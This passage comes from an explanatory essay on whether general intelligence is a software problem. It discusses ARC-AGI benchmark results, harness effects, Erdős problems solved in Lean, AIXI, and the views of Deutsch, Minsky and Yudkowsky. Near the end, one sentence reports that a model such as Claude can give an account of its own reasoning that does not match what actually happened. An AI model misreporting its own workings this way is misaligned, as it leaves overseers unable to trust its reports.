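The two learners are equally skilled, but the first is a hundred times as intelligent by this measure. A program with the winning strategy written in by its author would need no experience, but it would also score low, because the strategy counts as prior knowledge.

Nobody can calculate these quantities for a real language model, because we would have to know how much of the information in trillions of training tokens bears on the task. Chollet's practical solution is to make every test task new and to base the tasks only on knowledge that nearly all people share, which psychologists call Core Knowledge. It includes the ideas that objects persist, that shapes have an inside and an outside, and that some things act with a purpose.

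*On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all we ordinarily mean by intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical concern that the ARC tests may measure skill at one class of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence.

### From grids to games

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1, the original 2019 version, consists of a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the "before" grid in each pair into the "after" grid. A simple puzzle might go as follows.

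The first "before" grid is black, with a green ring in the middle and one black cell inside the ring. In the "after" grid, that cell is yellow. The rule could be to fill the ring or to colour the centre of the grid.

In the second pair, the ring is in a corner, and the grid also contains a green U that is open at the top. The "after" grid has yellow inside the ring but not inside the U, so the rule can't be to colour the centre or to fill every hollow green shape.

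In the third pair, a larger ring encloses six black cells, and all six turn yellow. The rule therefore isn't to add one yellow cell per ring.

The test grid contains four green shapes of different sizes, one of which has a single-cell gap. The solver has to produce the whole "after" grid, with yellow inside the three closed shapes and nothing inside the open one.

Most people would see this rule within seconds, but the next puzzle has a different one. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet and Mike Knoop founded, reports that people take about 30 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format but combines several rules or applies them in sequence, and people take about 300 seconds per puzzle.

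ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, replaces the still grids with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning, so the player has to explore, work out how the game behaves, guess the goal and plan a way to reach it. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

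The score depends on the number of moves. For each level that an AI system finishes:

level score = (human moves ÷ AI moves)²

If a person finishes a level in 10 moves, a system that takes 20 scores 25% for that level, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. A system scores nothing for a level it doesn't finish, and later levels count for more. A system that matches human efficiency on the first three levels of a five-level game and then gets stuck scores 40% for that game.

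ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person would not finish all of them. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize considered it for the test if at least two of them finished every level. The human move counts come only from players who completed the level, so they set a higher standard than average human performance.

### How the scores changed

| When | System | Test | Score | Conditions |
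|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Contest winner | ARC-AGI-1 | About 20% | Private puzzles |
| 2024 | Best contest result | ARC-AGI-1 | 53.5% | Private puzzles |
| May 2025 | OpenAI's o3 | ARC-AGI-2 | 3.0% | General-purpose model |
| 2025 | Contest winner | ARC-AGI-2 | 24% | Private puzzles, $0.20 each |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | ARC-AGI-3 | 0.50% | No added software |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | ARC-AGI-2 | 92.5% | General-purpose model |
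| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 62.7% | Standard harness, $26,098 in all |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | ARC-AGI-3 | 99.9% | OpenAI's own context management, $18,817 in all |

ARC Prize published the September results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* when OpenAI launched the model. A harness is the software that shows the game to the model and passes its moves back. Astra's two results differ in how much the model could remember between moves.

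Astra also used fewer moves than people on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, when run with OpenAI's context management and the highest reasoning setting. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out how a game behaves, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected move counts to keep distinguishing people from AI even after AI systems began to finish the games.

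These results are hard to reconcile with the classifier argument's premise that networks work only on inputs close to their training examples. A defender would have to show that the games were close to something in Astra's training, or that the harness was mainly responsible for the results.

### Methods that worked on ARC

The program that won the 2020 contest used no neural network. It had a library of simple, hand-coded operations and tried combinations of them until one reproduced the examples. For the ring puzzle, the operations might be "find the green shapes", "keep the closed ones" and "fill the inside with yellow".

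The number of combinations limits this approach. With 100 operations, there are 100 million sequences of four and 10 billion sequences of five, so a computer a hundred times faster can search sequences only one operation longer. The approach scored about 20% with little need for learning, but a person had supplied the useful ideas, and more compute would not have raised the score much.

Better-guided search can still solve some puzzles without a network. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes a program that favours short rules and uses hints about objects and shapes to decide what to try. The paper reports that the program solved 13.33% of ARC-AGI-2's public puzzles at $0.000035 each. It compares this with the leading 2025 contest scores, but those were on private puzzles that the contestants had never seen.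 Combining the program with the network that won the 2025 contest produced a score of 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, presumably because the two methods solve partly different puzzles.

Networks began to do well in 2024 with test-time training. Before answering a puzzle, the system makes altered copies of the puzzle's examples, for instance by rotating them or swapping colours, and runs some gradient descent on the copies, so its weights change for each puzzle. NVARC, the Nvidia team that won in 2025, combined test-time training with many artificial puzzles. Its network had 4 billion weights, which is small for a language model.

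A language model can also write programs. In June 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had GPT-4o write thousands of short programs for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, ran them on the examples and kept those that gave the right grids. This method replaces blind search with the network's educated guesses, which can be checked by running them. He reported about 50% accuracy on public puzzles.

Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer developed this idea in 2025 by training a model on its own attempts. A program that fails its puzzle still correctly solves a different puzzle, the one defined by the grids it produces, so failed attempts can be used as training examples. Their system solved 52% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test puzzles, and ARC Prize gave the work second place among the papers of 2025.

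Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's *Less is More* won first place. It introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, a network with two layers and about 7 million weights. NVARC's network has more than 500 times as many. The Tiny Recursive Model starts with a draft answer and a set of numbers that store its intermediate work. It updates those numbers several times, uses them to revise the draft, and then repeats these steps up to 16 times.

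Jolicoeur-Martineau's network is new mainly in how it is trained. It gets an error signal for each successive draft of its answer, rather than just for the final answer as an ordinary network does, so it learns to improve whatever draft it has. Jolicoeur-Martineau reported that it scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, beating several language models of the time that were thousands of times larger.

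The Tiny Recursive Model trained on ARC puzzles can do nothing else, though, and Jolicoeur-Martineau had to train separate networks for Sudoku and mazes. The ARC network's training included the worked examples from the same puzzles it would be tested on, each in many altered copies. The rules allow this because the answers to the test grids stay hidden, but it means that the network doesn't work out a new puzzle when first shown it. The work shows that a better training scheme can make up for a much smaller size on a narrow task. It may not do so for a system that also needs knowledge of law, chemistry and French, which has to be stored somewhere.

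The highest scores all came from large language models trained to write a chain of thought. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* argues that size alone did not produce these scores. Developers made language models vastly bigger between 2019 and 2024, but even the models of March 2026 did badly on ARC-AGI-1 without a chain of thought. Language models first made clear progress with OpenAI's o1 and o3, which used a new training method.

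That is good evidence that method matters, but the method was used on top of very large networks. None of the small systems described here solved even a third of ARC-AGI-2. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of work on the puzzles, found that systems of similar accuracy differed in cost-efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

Some of these methods are also merging. When ARC Prize let Astra run code, the model wrote a small set of programs for each game. In a maze with guards, it started with a route finder, added rules for combat and then for moving patrols, and wrote another program to check its predictions against what happened. Researchers had earlier built this kind of process around GPT-4o, whereas Astra carried it out by itself.

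### Whether the models had practised

ARC Prize thinks that leading models owe part of their success on its first two tests to practice. A developer can have a model invent and solve ARC-style puzzles, then check the answers automatically and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, the secret puzzles will probably resemble something the model has seen, even if none has leaked.

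Its main evidence is a line from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. ARC files store colours as numbers, and the model correctly referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, although the prompt mentioned neither the colour code nor ARC. The model's training data must have included ARC material. That doesn't prove that Google generated puzzles on purpose, because the public puzzles and many discussions of them are on the web.

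ARC Prize designed the third test to make this shortcut harder. It published only 25 games and kept 110 hidden, and the hidden games mostly use different mechanics. It also checked that the games differed from one another. If one program could solve two games and was at most half the combined length of two separate programs, the games were probably too similar.

Astra's score is therefore harder to explain by practice than a high score on ARC-AGI-2, but practice could still explain it. OpenAI had more than five months between the test's release and Astra's launch, and it could have trained the model on thousands of invented games. ARC Prize tries to discount results from systems that developers have specially prepared, but it cannot inspect a company's training data. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, written on launch day, complained that outsiders knew little about how the system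 worked.

Even if OpenAI did train Astra on such games, what the model learned would still have had to work on hidden games with different rules, so it would be something like a general skill at exploring strange games. People have this skill too, and many acquired it by playing video games. This kind of practice has fairly little bearing on the question of whether a network can handle an unfamiliar task.

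Prior practice matters much more for Chollet's definition, which divides skill by all the relevant experience. The ARC-AGI-3 score counts only the moves made within a game, not any practice the model had beforehand. Astra learned each new game in fewer moves than people needed, but we can't conclude that it is a more efficient learner overall, because nobody outside OpenAI knows how much relevant experience it already had.

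### What the harness contributed

Under the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes down. Under the Provider Adapter harness, Astra also kept its hidden reasoning from one move to the next, and OpenAI's software condensed the history when it became too long. These changes raised Astra's score from 62.7% to 99.9%.

OpenAI had argued for such a change in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) described a game in which, on the official leaderboard, no leading model had got past the first level. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels once it could retain its reasoning and condense its history.

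TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* makes the strongest case against the higher figure. Astra scored 96.7% under OpenAI's harness with its reasoning set to "none", but 62.7% under the Standard harness with maximum reasoning. TNW also points out that many reports, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the comparison exaggerated the new model's advance.

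How much this matters depends on what the harness supplies. In early tests, a team at Duke University built a harness for three of the public games, and ARC Prize then tried it on others. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on one version of a game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. The researchers' own strategy probably accounted for much of the gain, and it didn't transfer to the other game.

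OpenAI's arrangement gives Astra memory but no strategy for any game. Human players also remember their reasoning from one move to the next, so the 99.9% is the fairer figure for comparing Astra with people. The 62.7% is fairer for comparing it with other companies' models, and even that score is more than a hundred times the best in March.

Astra wrote notes under the Standard harness that recorded objects, coordinates and rules in a compact code it had invented, and then listed the moves it planned. Marcus found this "*extraordinarily* vindicating", and it does support his view that symbols are valuable. But he expected the symbols to come from a separate program joined to a network, and here a language model wrote them itself. He also said that nobody yet knows how robust this ability is.

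### What a solved game costs

Astra played a test set of 55 games, which cost about $475 a game under the Standard harness and about $342 with OpenAI's context management. ARC Prize paid its human players roughly $12.78 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Astra therefore cost about 30 times as much as a person per game attempted, though the gap per completed game is smaller because some human attempts failed.

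ARC Prize reports cost because a system with an unlimited budget could solve a puzzle by trying everything, which takes no intelligence. This objection would be serious if Astra had won by brute force. Its low move counts show that it didn't try everything in the games themselves, although it may have considered many possibilities before each move.

Prices also depend on what the comparison includes. The human fee mostly pays for a person's time. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a brain uses would cost about 0.067 cents per game as electricity, which makes the human hundreds of thousands of times cheaper. OpenAI's price, however, includes its hardware and presumably some profit. None of these figures bears much on whether a network can do the task. They matter more for judging how good today's methods are, and by that standard the brain is still far ahead.

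### Problems that nobody has solved

Unsolved problems in research mathematics avoid one weakness of the ARC tests, because nobody can train a model on answers that are not yet known. They also avoid the complaint that ARC measures skill at one kind of puzzle, because they come from several fields and people posed them long before anyone thought of using them to test AI.

Claims that a network has solved an open problem can be mistaken. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, claimed that GPT-5 had solved 10 open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists Erdős's problems, replied that GPT-5 had found solutions in published papers that he hadn't known about. The literature search was useful, but it was retrieval, which is what critics say language models do.

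Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (1 September 2026) describes a more careful test. Epoch, a research institute that tracks AI progress, asked Bloom to choose problems that were both important and difficult. He picked 68 of the 652 still open in August. A model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every step of a proof. It gets one attempt, $300 and 72 hours of working time. It can use only mathematical software and an offline collection of papers, with no internet access.

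GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, or 3%, and the other four models solved none. One solution was a counterexample that cost $218, and the other a proof that cost $247. Bloom judges that a solution to any of these problems would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person had produced it.

Epoch then made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups, which it didn't count towards the official score. Astra solved three more problems, bringing the total to five. It also solved the original two in six out of six and four out of four attempts, so those successes weren't luck. But all 172 attempts on the remaining problems failed. The further attempts cost more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the official run.

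The 3% probably understates what the model can do in mathematics, because writing a proof in Lean can be much harder than finding it. An OpenAI model had earlier settled a famous Erdős problem about distances between points with an 18-page proof, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. It had to include a proof of a deep theorem that the original could cite.

The number of solved problems has since risen quickly. By 29 October, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a collection of more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. The fixed-budget run is still the better guide to Astra's reliability, because a list of successes doesn't show how often a model fails.

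Specialists had failed to solve any of these 68 problems, in some cases for decades, and almost nobody could solve one in 72 hours, so we shouldn't read 2 out of 68 as we would a person's exam mark. A single solution is enough to refute the claim that a network can only return answers that someone has already found.

A critic can still say that Astra recombined known techniques, as most mathematical research does. The more interesting cases are the ones where the combination is new. Quanta Magazine reported in August 2026 that an earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem had used a branch of mathematics that nobody had successfully applied to that problem. Within days, other important problems had been solved with related techniques. This comes closer to Deutsch's idea of creating new explanations than anything in the ARC tests, although people had posed the question.

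Mathematics is also an unusually favourable field for these models, because they have a huge literature to learn from and Lean can check every attempt exactly. ARC Prize argued in its paper on the third test that current reasoning models can automate a field when they have both knowledge of it and clear feedback, and that human reasoning doesn't depend on such knowledge in the same way. The ARC-AGI-3 games are evidence against the need for prior knowledge, since Astra didn't know their rules. The games still gave it clear feedback, because a level is either completed or not. Neither test covers work such as running a school, where nobody can tell for years whether a decision was right.

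### What Chollet and ARC Prize conclude

In its September 2026 analysis, ARC Prize called Astra a "step-function change" in what leading models can do, but added, "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, said in OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, that the model was "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark". These statements are compatible because the benchmark's games have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says they don't represent the complexity of the real world.

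Older statements sound much more negative. On 3 October 2026, Afifi-Sabet's *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* reprinted Chollet's remark that OpenAI had "set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years". The article doesn't date the remark, but Chollet made it on a podcast in June 2024, before OpenAI had released its first reasoning model. Afifi-Sabet also writes that no language model has come close to the mark on ARC, a claim that was a month out of date. Chollet reviewed ARC Prize's September analysis before it appeared, so that analysis is a better guide to his present view than the podcast.

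His organisation had already changed its position on one important point by March 2026, when it published a paper crediting reasoning models with some "fluid intelligence", the ability to solve problems they have no stored method for. In the same paper, it wrote that machines capable of highly efficient adaptation and major innovation were "still well outside our reach". The paper came out more than five months before Astra, and the later analysis is less dismissive.

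ARC Prize said from the start that beating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, and it describes the gap between people and machines as a moving target. A supporter of neural networks might complain that it brings out a harder test whenever machines pass the last one. But Chollet set an end point in December 2024, when he wrote that AGI will have arrived once nobody can devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI.

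ARC Prize is considering how to test AI systems for open-ended innovation and self-improvement. Most people would find these hard too. If its next test covers them, that would suggest that on-screen puzzles that are easy for people but hard for AI are running out.

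## What it means to call general intelligence a software problem

A trained neural network is software, even though its weights come from training. People often use the know-how claim as an argument against neural networks, but this wrongly assumes that developers must choose between networks and better software.

### Programs that nobody wrote

Andrej Karpathy, then head of AI at Tesla, made this point in the 2017 essay *Software 2.0*. He imagines a space of all possible programs. A programmer picks one program from it by writing code. Someone who trains a network instead chooses a goal, such as winning at Go, and an architecture, which limits the search to one region of the space. Gradient descent then searches that region for a program that meets the goal.

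Karpathy compares training with compiling, the step that turns a programmer's code into instructions a machine can run. For a network, the dataset and the architecture are the source code, and the trained weights are the compiled program. When a network goes wrong, developers add examples of the cases it got wrong and train it again, instead of editing the code as they would with ordinary software.

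By 2017 trained networks had overtaken hand-written methods at recognising images, transcribing speech and playing Go. Karpathy argues that this happened because, for many problems, it is much easier to collect examples of the right behaviour than to write down how to produce it. Almost anyone can say whether a photograph shows a cat, but nobody can list the rules they use to decide. He admits that developers may have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understand and a 99% accurate one they don't.

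Karpathy predicts in the essay that AGI will "certainly be written in Software 2.0", his name for programs found by training. His evidence doesn't justify that much confidence. He expects training to prevail where developers can test a program easily and repeatedly, as they can in Go by checking who won. Nobody has an equally easy test for whether a program has produced a good new scientific idea.

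### Three readings of the know-how claim

If networks count as software, the statement that AGI is a software problem can mean several things:

| Reading | What people have to produce | Could the result be a network? | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-writing | The intelligence itself, as rules and procedures | No | A trained system that is generally intelligent |
| Learning | A better learning algorithm | Yes | Today's methods reach AGI just by scaling |
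| Theory | An explanation of what general intelligence is | Yes, if the theory allows it | Someone builds AGI without being able to explain it |

Calling general intelligence a software problem excludes neural networks only if it means that people must write the software by hand. It can also mean that a machine could learn the software, which fits Turing's 1950 plan to build a child machine and educate it, as well as the views of several people who run or advise AI laboratories.

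One of them is Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. He told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI's Next Breakthroughs*, that AGI will probably need one or two more big breakthroughs. His candidates include better planning, better memory and continual learning, in which a system in use learns from new experience and retains what it learns. But he is sure that large networks trained on broad data will be a key component of AGI, and he questions only whether they will be all of it. Hassabis thus accepts that ideas are missing but rejects the classifier argument.

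Hassabis also proposes the "Einstein test", in which a model would have to rediscover relativity from the evidence that Einstein had. Albergotti (2026), in *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science*, answers "probably not" for today's models and describes what they lack as a "missing algorithmic piece". The test would be hard to run, because today's models were trained on thousands of accounts of relativity. A new model would have to be trained only on text from before Einstein's work. There is much less of that text, so a failure could be due to a shortage of data rather than to the algorithm.

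### A general agent that nobody can run

In one sense, people already have an algorithm for general intelligence. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined AIXI, an imaginary agent that acts, observes the results and receives rewards in the form of numbers. It starts with no knowledge of its environment and chooses each action as follows:

1. Consider every program that could be producing what the agent observes.
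2. Discard the programs that disagree with anything it has observed so far.
3. Give each remaining program a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in binary digits (bits), so that a program one bit longer counts half as much.
4. Work out the reward that each course of action would earn under each program, multiply it by the program's weight, and add up the results.
5. Take the first action of the best course, observe what happens and start again.

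Suppose that only two programs fit the observations so far, one 10 bits long and the other 13 bits long. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192. According to the shorter program, pressing a red button earns 1 point and a blue button earns nothing. According to the longer one, red earns nothing and blue earns 10 points. The weighted rewards are:

red: 1 ÷ 1,024 + 0 ≈ 0.00098

blue: 0 + 10 ÷ 8,192 ≈ 0.00122

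AIXI presses blue, although it assigns the shorter program eight times the probability of the longer one. If no points arrive, it discards the longer program and presses red next time. AIXI starts with no information about buttons, and the same procedure would apply to chess or chemistry.

The first step is the problem, because there are infinitely many programs, some of them never finish running, and no method can identify all of those in advance. Hutter therefore described a limited version that considers only programs up to length *l* and runs each for at most time *t*. Choosing a single action then takes about *t* × 2^*l*. Even with programs of only 100 bits, about as much information as a dozen typed characters, that is roughly 10³⁰ times *t*.

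AIXI also has a theoretical weakness that more compute wouldn't remove. A program's length depends on the programming language, and Jan Leike and Hutter showed in 2015 that a poor choice of language can make AIXI behave badly forever. For example, it might do nothing because it gives too much weight to programs in which any action is punished, and so it never gets evidence that those programs are wrong.

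Levin search shows how much longer it can take to solve a problem without knowing which program solves it. Leonid Levin published this method in 1973 for problems whose solutions are easy to check. It runs all programs side by side, so one that never finishes can't block the rest, and it gives shorter programs more of the computer's time. A program of *n* bits gets about 1/2ⁿ of that time. If that program can solve the problem, Levin search will too, but it will take about 2ⁿ times as long as running the program alone.

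This table shows the delay for a program that would solve the problem in a millionth of a second:

| Length in bits | Slowed by a factor of | Time to find the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 million | 1 second |
| 40 | 10¹² | 13 days |
| 60 | 10¹⁸ | 37,000 years |
| 100 | 10³⁰ | 3 million times the age of the universe |

The table also shows roughly how much knowledge shortens the search. If someone already knows 60 of the 100 bits, only 40 are left to find, and the search takes 13 days. Each further known bit halves the compute needed, so a good idea can help more than any hardware anyone could build.

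Gradient descent needs far less computation than Levin search because the slope of the error shows which way to move every weight at once. A network with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each is a program of 1.6 trillion bits, which no version of Levin search could find. Training also doesn't have to find one particular setting of the weights, because a great many work about equally well. But gradient descent searches only the programs that fit the chosen architecture, and it may settle on a poor one.

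Whether anyone knows how to build AGI therefore depends on how much compute they have. With unlimited compute, AIXI might be good enough. But the claim about know-how concerns the computers we have, and AIXI and Levin search don't show that any algorithm would be good enough on those. The best evidence that one would be is the brain, which achieves general intelligence with little compute.

### Deutsch's argument for theory first

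The best-known case for the theory reading is "Creative Blocks", an essay that David Deutsch wrote for the magazine Aeon. The Oxford Martin School (2012) published a shortened version. Together with what Deutsch has said elsewhere, the argument runs as follows:

1. A general-purpose computer with enough time and memory can imitate any physical object in as much detail as we like.
2. The brain is a physical object, so some program would make a computer generally intelligent.
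3. The brain is itself a general-purpose computer, so people differ from today's machines mainly in the program they run.
4. What is special about that program is that it creates explanations, by guessing and then criticising its guesses.
5. Nobody can write such a program without first having a theory of how this works.
6. So the missing piece is a theory, and finding it is a job for philosophy.

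Because of the phrase "enough time and memory", the first two steps are an argument that AGI is possible, but they don't show that today's computers are fast enough, and neither does the third. Deutsch told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *David Deutsch*, that brains and computers can run the same programs and differ only in speed and memory. But a computer from 1950 was also a general-purpose machine, and it could not have run a language model in any useful amount of time.

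The conclusion rests mainly on the fifth step, and evolution is a counterexample to that step. Natural selection produced people who create explanations, without being guided by a theory. Deutsch's account of how this happened strengthens the objection. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a podcast episode from September 2025, he suggests that creativity evolved so that our ancestors could learn complicated behaviour from one another. An ape can copy a gesture, but someone who works out what the gesture is for needs far fewer demonstrations. On this account, people only later began to use creativity to invent things such as better campfires, as a rare side effect.

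If that is right, evolution produced the program for creating explanations while selecting for something else, the ability to learn from others. Training a network to predict what people write might also produce that program, or it might fail to, just as the network that predicted orbits didn't learn Newton's law. Evolution took hundreds of millions of years and whole populations, so working from a theory could still take far less time and trial and error. But Deutsch makes the stronger claim that a theory is a prerequisite.

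Deutsch's full essay also argues that programmers cannot specify creativity by its results. If they test a program meant to explain dark matter against a list of acceptable explanations, it can pass only by producing an explanation they already had. One reply is that a test doesn't have to be a list of answers. Lean accepts correct proofs that nobody has written before, which is how GPT-6 Astra got credit for solving open problems. But science has no equivalent of Lean. We can automatically check whether a proposed explanation fits the data, but the orbit network fitted its data very well without explaining anything. Deutsch is right that nobody knows how to score a good explanation, although this is a gap in our tests as much as in our philosophy.

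Deutsch's dismissal of learning from repeated experience is weaker. He had seen thousands of calendars on which the year began with 19, yet he was not surprised when years began to start with 20. A learner that expected the past to repeat itself would have been surprised. This is a fair objection to a very simple learner, but a system like AIXI that had seen people count could also use the short program "add 1 each year", which fits all the same calendars and predicts the 20. Critics of the essay complained that Deutsch never mentions such methods.

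### One missing idea or many

Deutsch thinks the solution could be short. Humans create explanations and chimpanzees don't, so he reasons that the information needed to create them must lie in the small difference between human and chimpanzee DNA. He finds it plausible that "just a single idea" separates us from AGI.

The human and chimpanzee genomes differ at about 35 million single letters, not counting longer insertions and deletions. At two bits a letter, that is 70 million bits, or about 9 megabytes, and most of these differences probably have nothing to do with thinking. That is small for a piece of software, but the differences build on everything the two species share, including sight, memory and the ability to learn by trial and error. A small change might be enough to turn an ape's brain into a human one and still be no use to an engineer who doesn't have an ape's brain to start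 from.

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term AGI, replied to Deutsch within weeks. He agreed that AGI is possible but gave more ordinary reasons for its absence: computers had been too weak, researchers who aimed at general intelligence had received very little money, and it is hard to get many complicated components to work together in one system. He doubted that any single insight would remove that last difficulty.

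Computers and budgets have grown enormously since then, and AI systems have improved with them, as Goertzel's reply would lead us to expect. This doesn't prove him right, because researchers also had new ideas in those years. The transformer, for example, did not exist in 2012, and more money would not have produced it immediately. Goertzel's third obstacle is also a lack of know-how, though of a different kind from Deutsch's.

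Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued against a single answer in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990). He blames the search for one on envy of physics, where a few laws explain a great deal. He thinks AI should learn from biology instead, because evolution gave the brain thousands of specialised parts. To understand "Mary gave Jack the book", a person pictures the scene, knows what usually happens when people give things, and assumes something about why Mary did it. Minsky believes that each of these needs its own kind of representation, and that the real problem is how to manage them all.

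If Minsky is right, the know-how claim is still true but much less encouraging, because finding a thousand methods and a way to coordinate them is a large project. His paper also shows the risk of judging a method by its current state. He wrote that networks were "virtually unable to do more than one thing at a time" because they lacked good short-term memory. A transformer can use many thousands of words of context, and a single network can now write code, translate and discuss pictures. Minsky had blamed the architecture rather than networks in general, and a new architecture did remove much of the problem.

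### What Deutsch says about language models

Deutsch has not changed his mind about the main point. In the Sana interview he says that he writes perhaps twice as fast with the help of language models and expects them to get better, but he calls the direction of their progress "almost the opposite" of the one that leads to AGI. When asked what a sign of AGI would be, he says it would be a book or paper that explained what general intelligence is and why a program with certain properties would have it, not anything a machine did.

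Success at unfamiliar tasks doesn't impress Deutsch either. He told Patel that a wolf chasing a rabbit through a forest finds a way through even though it has never seen that arrangement of trees. He credits this to a very sophisticated program in the wolf's genes, with no creativity involved. He could say the same of an AI system that works out the rules of an unfamiliar game.

Patel objected that a cat may jump onto a door handle without having seen another cat do it, which looks like a guess followed by a test. Deutsch replied that the program that lets a cat jump onto a branch could also produce this behaviour. He may be right about cats, but someone can attribute anything a system does to a clever enough stored program. Without a theory of what such a program can't do, behaviour alone could never show that a machine was creative.

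Later in September 2025, however, Deutsch accepted a test of behaviour. Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI if...* reports a public conversation in which Altman imagined a future model that worked out a theory of quantum gravity, which physicists have sought for about a century, and could tell the story of how it did so and why it chose that problem. Deutsch agreed that this would be convincing. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he explains that we recognise people as general intelligences by their stories, because thinking is "primarily about choosing motivations".

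Windows Central objects that a system could solve quantum gravity and still be ignorant of most other subjects. That matters if AGI means doing most kinds of work, but Deutsch has never defined it that way. His agreement to Altman's test is more awkward for his own argument, because if a scaled-up language model passed, people would have built an AGI without the theory that Deutsch calls a prerequisite. He presumably doesn't expect this to happen, but it would prove the theory reading wrong.

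No system has passed this test. Astra proved mathematical statements that specialists had failed to prove, but people had chosen the problems. A model can also give a plausible account of how it did something that has little to do with what happened, as Claude did when it described how it had added two numbers. So the account would need checking against evidence of how the model worked.

### What Yudkowsky said about networks

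Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 essay "Logical or Connectionist AI?" is also often cited in this debate. "Connectionist" is an older word for neural network research. Yudkowsky complains that people treated logic and networks as the only two options, so every failure of logical AI seemed to count in favour of networks. He compares this to saying that AI technique 283 has failed, so everyone should adopt technique 420. There are countless other techniques, and the failure of 283 is not evidence for or against any of them.

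He also said that neural networks had themselves failed to produce real AI for 30 years, but that he drew no conclusion from this. He was much more confident that traditional symbolic systems would not be generally intelligent, even on a computer "the size of the moon". He said this followed from his view of what intelligence is, and that the long list of failed systems was no evidence for it.

The essay contains one piece of evidence for the know-how claim. By Yudkowsky's count, it took 17 years to get from the perceptron in 1957 to backpropagation in 1974. In hindsight the step seemed so simple to him that he would have guessed a few hours, or three days at most. So simple ideas can stay undiscovered for a long time even while capable people work on the problem. However, backpropagation didn't lead to practical deep networks for several more decades, partly because computers were too slow,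 so the missing idea was only part of what was needed.

People later disputed whether Yudkowsky had been wrong about networks. Critics, including the AI safety researcher Alex Turner, have pointed to his writing from this period as evidence that he doubted networks would lead to AGI. Defenders reply that he was attacking the way people marketed networks. In a related post, he had argued that a machine which shares one feature with the brain needn't share its intelligence, a claim compatible with some network being intelligent. One defender says Yudkowsky's real objection was that nobody could understand networks well enough to make them safe, and that he, like nearly everyone, was mistaken about how soon they would work.

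The essay never claims that networks can't be generally intelligent, which supports its defenders on the logic of the argument. But its critics have support on Yudkowsky's attitude to networks. He wrote in the comments below the essay that he was "no fan of neurons", and nothing in the essay suggests that he expected networks to lead the field within a decade or so.

By 2023 his view had clearly changed. In a TED talk he said that companies scaling up AI would at some point produce something smarter than humanity, and his "wild guess" was that this would take zero to two more breakthroughs as big as the transformer. That is close to Hassabis's estimate, and both men expect those breakthroughs to improve networks. By including zero, he allows for the possibility that the know-how claim is already false.

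### How far systems without networks have got

Cyc is the largest attempt to write general intelligence by hand. Its developers give it statements such as "every dog is an animal" and "no animal is in two places at once", and the program combines them. Given that Fido is a dog and is in Paris, it can infer that Fido is not in London. Douglas Lenat, who started the project, hoped that Cyc would eventually contain enough knowledge to learn the rest by reading.

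In 1986 Lenat estimated that this would take about 250,000 rules. In a 2025 history of the project, Yuxi Liu puts the eventual total at about 30 million statements, 2,000 person-years of work and $200 million. That is 120 times Lenat's estimate, and each statement took about seven minutes of work and cost about $7. Cyc found some commercial uses in specialised fields, but it never began to learn from reading as Lenat had hoped.

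One of Lenat's stories shows why the work was so slow. Cyc contained the statement that people have no electrical parts. When it was told that a man called Fred was shaving with an electric razor, it inferred that "Fred while shaving" had electrical parts and produced the question of whether he was still a person. Correcting each such mistake takes another statement, which may have exceptions of its own. Minsky described the same pattern in 1990, when he wrote that a rule that seems general within one special field collects more and more exceptions as the field widens. He thought this was why robots could assemble machinery in a factory but couldn't help with housework.

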